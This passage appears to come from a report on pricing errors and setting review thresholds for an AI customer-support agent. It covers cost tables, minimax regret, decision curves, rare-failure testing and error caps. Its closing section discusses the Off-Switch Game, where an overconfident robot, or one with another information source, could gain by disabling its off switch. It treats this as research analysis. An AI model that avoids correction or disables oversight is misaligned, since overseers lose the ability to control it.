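| Main loss | $40 not recovered | 15% more customers leave, at $1,200 each | 25% lead to theft, at $7,800 each |
| Other losses | $10 | $20 | $45 |
| Error cost, c_e | $50 | $200 | about $2,000 |
| Plausible range | $45 to $55 | $130 to $270 | $1,000 to $4,000 |
| Review cost, c_r | $5 | $5 | $10 |
| Threshold | 0.875 | 0.969 | 0.994 |
| Threshold across the range | 0.861 to 0.886 | 0.952 to 0.977 | 0.988 to 0.997 |

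The threshold for issuing refunds hardly changes across the range of cost estimates, so further research into that cost would waste money. For account changes, the agent's allowable error rate is four times as high at one end of the range as at the other. The company should focus its research there, and if the range stays wide, it will need a rule that doesn't depend on a single best estimate.

These figures go out of date at different speeds. A reasonable schedule might be:

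| Estimate | Revise | Revise sooner if |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's error rates | Every month, from audits | The model, its instructions or the refund policy changes |
| Review cost | Every quarter | Wages change or a backlog builds up |
| Share of errors that reviewers catch | Every quarter, with planted errors | New reviewers start or the review screen changes |
| Loss from a wrongly issued refund | Every quarter | The average refund changes by more than 20% |
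| Lost customers | Every year | A competitor or a price change makes customers more likely to leave |
| Cost of an account theft | Every year | A theft occurs or a new kind of fraud appears |

The agent's error rates should be rechecked first because they can drift within weeks, as Zhang and Esposito found with their interviewing agent. Small changes in cost matter much less. If the cost of a wrongly issued refund rises from $50 to $60, the threshold rises only from 0.875 to 0.896.

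## What if the losses are unknown, extreme or disputed?

Misestimating the cost of an error matters only where it changes the agent's decision. Suppose a company prices a wrong refund at $25 when the true cost is $50. The refund threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.80, so the agent acts on refunds between those values when it should escalate them, while its decisions on all other refunds stay the same. At p = 0.85, for example, acting costs $2.50 more on average than a review.

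The first example in this report had 1,000 refunds with a p of 0.999, 0.98 or 0.80. Varying the error cost between $25 and $250 doesn't change the decision on any of them. For the account changes in that example, the same is true between $250 and $5,000.

Underestimating a loss does more harm per case than overestimating it, because a needless review wastes at most its own cost. If the company's figure is a tenth of the true loss, a single case can waste up to nine times the review cost. Overestimating can still be expensive in total if most cases fall just above the correct threshold.

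Mistakes about costs can also cancel out mistakes about confidence, or add to them. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) shows that when a doctor has to estimate both a patient's risk and the value of treatment, only the sum of the two estimates affects the decision. If the company mistakenly prices a wrong refund at $100, the threshold rises to 0.95. This acts like the guard band described earlier and cancels 5 points of overconfidence. If the company then recalibrates the agent but keeps the $100 estimate, it starts paying for needless reviews.

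### Choosing a threshold from a range of costs

Estimates of the loss from a wrong account change ranged from $1,000 to $4,000, with a best estimate of $2,000. A review cost $10 and caught 80% of errors. The company could use the range of loss estimates to set a threshold in several ways.

| Rule | Error cost used | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | $2,000 | 0.9938 |
| Average, if every cost in the range is equally likely | $2,500 | 0.9950 |
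| Minimax regret | $2,500 | 0.9950 |
| Worst case | $4,000 | 0.9969 |

The company needs only the mean error cost, because expected loss is proportional to the error cost. It should average the costs first and then calculate the threshold. Averaging the thresholds for $1,000 and $4,000 instead would give 0.9922, which is the correct threshold for an error cost of only $1,600.

Minimax regret is for a company that can give a range but no probabilities within it. Regret is the extra loss from a decision compared with the best decision for the true cost. The company works out the largest possible regret for each option and picks the option where it is smaller. For an account change with p = 0.996:

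- If the agent acts and an error costs $4,000, a $10 review would have prevented an expected loss of $12.80, so the regret is $2.80.
- If the agent escalates and an error costs $1,000, the $10 review prevents only $3.20, so the regret is $6.80.

The agent should therefore act. The two regrets are equal at p = 0.995, the threshold for the midpoint of the cost range. Dominitz and Manski describe a similar rule, in which a doctor who knows only that a patient's risk lies between two values uses the midpoint.

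The worst-case rule, also called minimax cost, would escalate this case because it depends only on the $4,000. Another weakness of the rule, described in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022), is that costs no decision can change may still determine which scenario counts as worst. A planner choosing how many power stations to build could end up preparing for whichever future has the most expensive hydrogen infrastructure. Regret avoids this because it compares decisions within each scenario.

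The weakness of minimax regret is that it depends entirely on the ends of the range. If one employee persuades the others to raise the maximum to $10,000, the threshold rises to 0.9977, however unlikely that loss is. A company with any evidence about probabilities should use the mean.

The company can reduce its maximum regret further by reviewing a random share of identical cases. At p = 0.996, reviewing 29% of account changes and letting the agent act on the rest lowers the maximum average regret from $2.80 to about $1.98. The random reviews also help the company measure the agent's error rate.

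Accurate losses can matter more than accurate probabilities. In one of Dominitz and Manski's calculations, four groups of patients needed four different thresholds. A planner with perfect probabilities but a single threshold for everyone had a maximum regret of 0.28, on a scale where 1 is the value of perfect health. A planner who knew each group's losses but had no information about risk had a maximum regret of 0.20. These are worst cases, so typical results could differ.

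### Comparing confidence signals before settling the cost

A company may have to decide whether a confidence signal is worth using before anyone agrees on how bad an error would be. Doctors have the same problem with tests and risk models, because patients differ in how they weigh a missed disease against an unnecessary treatment. In *Decision curve analysis*, Vickers and Elkin (2006) proposed plotting a model's benefit across the range of plausible thresholds.

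Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, use prostate biopsies as their example. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one serious cancer has a threshold of 10%, which implies that missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. (The earlier audit formula would give ten, because it doesn't subtract the cost of the biopsy that a patient with cancer needs anyway.)

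For an agent, the benefit at a given error cost is:

net benefit = errors caught − needless reviews × c_r/(c_e − c_r)

The table applies this to the 1,000 refunds from the first example, assuming each review costs $5 and the reviewer makes no mistakes. Reviewing nothing always has a net benefit of zero.

| Error cost | Review everything | Use the agent's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | −297.9 | 0 |
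| $50 | −81.6 | 11.1 |
| $500 | 16.8 | 22.2 |
| $10,000 | 26.1 | 26.1 |

The agent's confidence is useful when an error costs between $25 and $5,000. The company should review nothing if an error costs less than that, and everything if it costs more. If everyone agrees that a wrong refund costs between $30 and $300, the company can start using the agent's confidence and settle the exact figure later.

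The numbers in a column can't simply be averaged, because they are measured in caught errors, and a caught error is worth $45 in the second row and $9,995 in the last. Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*. They compare decision curves, which plot benefit, with Brier curves, which plot loss. Both rank the same model best at any one threshold, but adding up either curve across thresholds requires further assumptions about the costs.

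Common measures of accuracy already contain such assumptions. According to *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), only three of the seven measures it examined (accuracy, the Brier score and log loss) correspond to an average loss from yes-or-no decisions. Accuracy gives both kinds of error the same loss, which the paper describes as a strong assumption. Expected calibration error doesn't correspond to any average loss, so an agent with a lower calibration error can still make decisions that lead to greater losses.

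*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the Brier score that covers only plausible costs. If a wrong refund costs between $25 and $100, the threshold lies between 0.80 and 0.95. The method treats any confidence above 0.95 as 0.95 and any below 0.80 as 0.80, because differences outside that range can't change a decision. It then calculates the usual Brier score and subtracts the score a perfect model would get after the same adjustment.

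Comparing models only over the range of plausible thresholds can change which one looks best. Guidelines recommend a preventive drug to women whose risk of breast cancer is above a threshold, but the recommended threshold varies from 1.66% to 3%. Flores and colleagues trained one model to focus on risks around 2%. It had the worst ordinary Brier score of the four models they compared, but its average loss within the recommended range was about 18% lower than the others'.

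### Losses too large to test for

Suppose the support agent could also approve payments to suppliers, and a wrong payment could cost $10 million. If a review costs $5, the agent may act alone only when its chance of error is below 5/10,000,000, or one in 2 million. To be 95% confident that the agent meets this limit, the company would need to check about 6 million cases and find no errors. At $5 each, those checks would cost $30 million, three times the loss from one such payment.

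Engineers call this zero-failure testing, and it works for moderately rare failures. The safety protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had a target of one failure in 10,000 demands. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), 99% confidence requires between 10,000 and 100,000 tests, which is feasible in simulation.

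Aircraft software has a much stricter target. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that is allowed to fail only once in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average to appear. Fixing bugs as they turn up doesn't help enough, because the last few would take far too long to find.

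Adding a second agent to check the first may not bring the error rate within the limit, because the two may make the same mistakes. If each is wrong once in 2,000 cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong only once in 4 million. But if the second agent repeats just 1% of the first one's errors, both are wrong at least once in 200,000 cases, ten times the limit. Nobody can confirm by testing that such rare failures are independent, and Butler and Finelli raise the same objection to running several separately written programs side by side.

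Testing can also miss whole kinds of failure. An agent may handle thousands of invoices correctly, then pay a fraudulent one in a format it has never seen. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next session contains a new kind of failure. The classic estimate, from 1953, is the number of kinds of failure seen exactly once divided by the number of sessions. If four kinds of failure each occurred exactly once in 10,000 sessions, the chance is about 4 in 10,000.

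Their method replaces this estimate with an upper limit that stays valid however often the developer checks it. With an ordinary confidence limit, a developer who checks after every session and stops as soon as the limit looks good will stop too early more often than the stated confidence suggests. The method still needs a great many sessions to establish a rate of one in 2 million, and it counts a trivial new failure the same as a disastrous one.

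Making the loss smaller may be a better solution. If the payment system rejects anything above $5,000, and that is the most a wrong payment can cost, the threshold is 0.999, which the company can verify with about 3,000 cases. Larger payments would go to a person, and spending far more than $5 on each review would be justified. Even if only one in 10,000 is wrong, the expected loss on a $10 million payment is $1,000, and a reviewer who catches 80% of errors reduces it to $200. A second reviewer who catches 80% of the remaining errors prevents another $160.

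### Limits instead of prices

Many people would rather set a limit than assign a numerical loss to a disaster. The Neyman–Pearson approach caps the rate of the worse error and then makes the other error as rare as possible. An agent using this approach would escalate as few cases as possible while keeping unreviewed errors below, say, 1% of all cases.

Conformal risk control uses past cases to choose the threshold for such a cap. The company picks the lowest threshold at which (unreviewed errors + 1)/(past cases + 1) is at most 1%. With 999 past cases, it can allow up to nine unreviewed errors. The average rate of unreviewed errors on new cases stays within 1%, provided they resemble the old ones. The method doesn't solve the testing problem, because a cap of one in 2 million would require about 2 million past cases even if none contained an error.

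A very strict cap can also leave the agent with almost nothing to do on its own. On Turan's set of difficult coding actions, letting no dangerous action through meant escalating nearly all the safe ones too. Dominitz and Manski object more generally that Neyman–Pearson tests account for how often errors occur but not for how much is lost each time. For example, a $60 mix-up and a $14,500 theft count equally toward a 1% cap.

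Other limits don't depend on error rates. A company can require approval for every account change, or forbid the agent to make any. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models mostly explains the reasons for good behaviour, but it keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. Firm rules are easier to predict and test than case-by-case judgement, and it is harder to argue a model out of them.

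The usual reply is that a limit on errors implicitly sets a price for them, and for caps this is largely right. In the example with 1,000 refunds, the agent meets a cap at the lowest cost by escalating the least certain refunds first. The cap then implies a price per error equal to the cost of avoiding one more.

| Cap on unreviewed errors | Reviews per 1,000 refunds | Implied price of an error |
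|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83 | $25 |
| 0.5% | 180 | $250 |
| 0.05% | 500 | $5,000 |

Few managers choosing between a 1% and a 0.5% error cap would realise that they were choosing between a price of $25 and $250 per error. The implied price also changes with the agent. If a new version raises p from 0.80 to 0.95 on the hardest refunds, the same 1% cap implies a price of $100, although a wrong refund does no more damage than before. A company that knows roughly what an error costs should therefore set the price and let the error rate vary.

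The reply is weaker against firm rules. Taken literally, a rule that every account change needs approval implies an infinite error cost, like the approval triggers discussed earlier. But the company may have no way to tell a case at p = 0.999999 from one at 0.999. If its most confident account changes are right 99.9% of the time, a $5 review of every one makes sense if an error costs more than $5,000. A firm rule can also make sense if a thief can manipulate the agent's confidence. So a firm rule can be the cheapest policy at ordinary error costs when the agent's high confidence is unreliable. A company should reconsider the rule if the confidence becomes more reliable.

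### Whose losses count?

Taguchi counted losses to everyone in society, so Maghsoodloo and colleagues recommend including all of these losses when calculating k. The break-even rule works with any definition of loss, so a company could enter only its own losses.

The difference is largest when the agent's mistake mainly harms somebody else. Suppose the agent wrongly refuses an $80 refund to a customer who can't easily switch to another company. The customer loses the $80 and spends time worth $20 on complaints. The company spends $20 answering them but keeps the $80.

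| Losses counted | Cost of the wrong refusal | Threshold for refusing |
|---|---|---|
| The company's only | −$60 (a gain) | none, so never escalate |
| Everyone's, with the $80 cancelling out | $40 | 0.875 |
| Everyone's, ignoring the company's gain | $120 | 0.958 |

On the first view, the company profits from the mistake and has no reason to pay for a review. On the second, the $80 is a transfer that makes one side poorer and the other richer by the same amount. On the third, the company shouldn't get credit for keeping money it owes. The earlier estimate of $200 for a wrong refusal follows the third view, since it didn't subtract the unpaid refund.

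Counting everyone's losses can lead to fewer reviews. A wrongly issued refund costs the company $50, but $40 of that goes to the customer. If the customer's gain offsets that part of the company's loss, the total loss is only $10 and the threshold falls from 0.90 to 0.50. Most companies would reject that threshold, partly because easy refunds would attract fraud, a loss the $10 doesn't include.

Comparing the thresholds that two views imply shows how much the disagreement matters, though it can't settle which view is right. If one manager favours a threshold of 0.875 and another 0.958, they agree on every refusal outside that range. They can put both thresholds into the system and debate a sample of the cases that fall in between.

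A regulator can also bring the company's losses closer to the combined losses in the table. Suppose the company has to repay the $80 and add $20 for the customer's time whenever a wrong refusal is discovered. If every wrong refusal is discovered, each one costs the company $40, the same as the combined loss. If only half are discovered, the company still gains an average of $10 from each wrong refusal, so the compensation would have to be higher.

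Even people on the same side of a transaction can disagree about the losses. *Decision curve analysis revisited* describes the balance between the two kinds of medical error as subjective, varying between doctors and between patients. Turan's simulated reviewers also disagreed about which actions were risky. The company could let each customer choose whether to get a phone call before an account change.

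### Uncertainty about what people want

An agent that doesn't know what somebody wants can ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when asking is in the agent's interest, using a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

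Suppose a customer complains about a late order, and the agent could cancel it. Cancelling has a 60% chance of being worth $30 to the customer and a 40% chance of doing $20 of harm.

- If the agent cancels at once, the average benefit is 0.6 × $30 − 0.4 × $20 = $10.
- If it does nothing, the benefit is zero.
- If it asks, and the customer agrees only when cancelling helps, the average benefit is 0.6 × $30 = $18.

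Asking is worth $8 more than acting, because a perfect review prevents an expected loss of (1 − p)c_e, with p = 0.60 and c_e = $20. Asking is free in the game, but here it would still be worthwhile if it cost $5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by waiting for a person who always makes the right choice, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. For a support agent, p therefore has to cover the customer's wishes as well as the facts. An agent that is 99% sure a refund is due but only 80% sure the customer wants store credit has a p of about 0.79 for issuing credit.

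The result depends on several conditions, including that the person chooses well enough. If the customer in the example gives the wrong answer more than about 31% of the time, cancelling at once has a higher average benefit than asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, where the car shouldn't let the child switch it off.

The robot also has a reason to wait only if it is uncertain what the person wants. If it is sure, it gains nothing by waiting, and even a small chance of a wrong answer makes waiting worse than acting. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a different model, where a robot facing an imperfect person keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain. Overconfidence about refunds wastes money, but here it would give the robot a reason to avoid correction.

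The result can fail if the robot has another source of information, because the robot might then do better to disable the switch, find out what the person wants, and decide for itself. The result also requires the robot to aim at the person's benefit. An agent that maximises the profit of the company in the refusal example has no reason to ask the customer anything.

An agent can also be too uncertain. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to wait but less able to pick a good action to propose, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.
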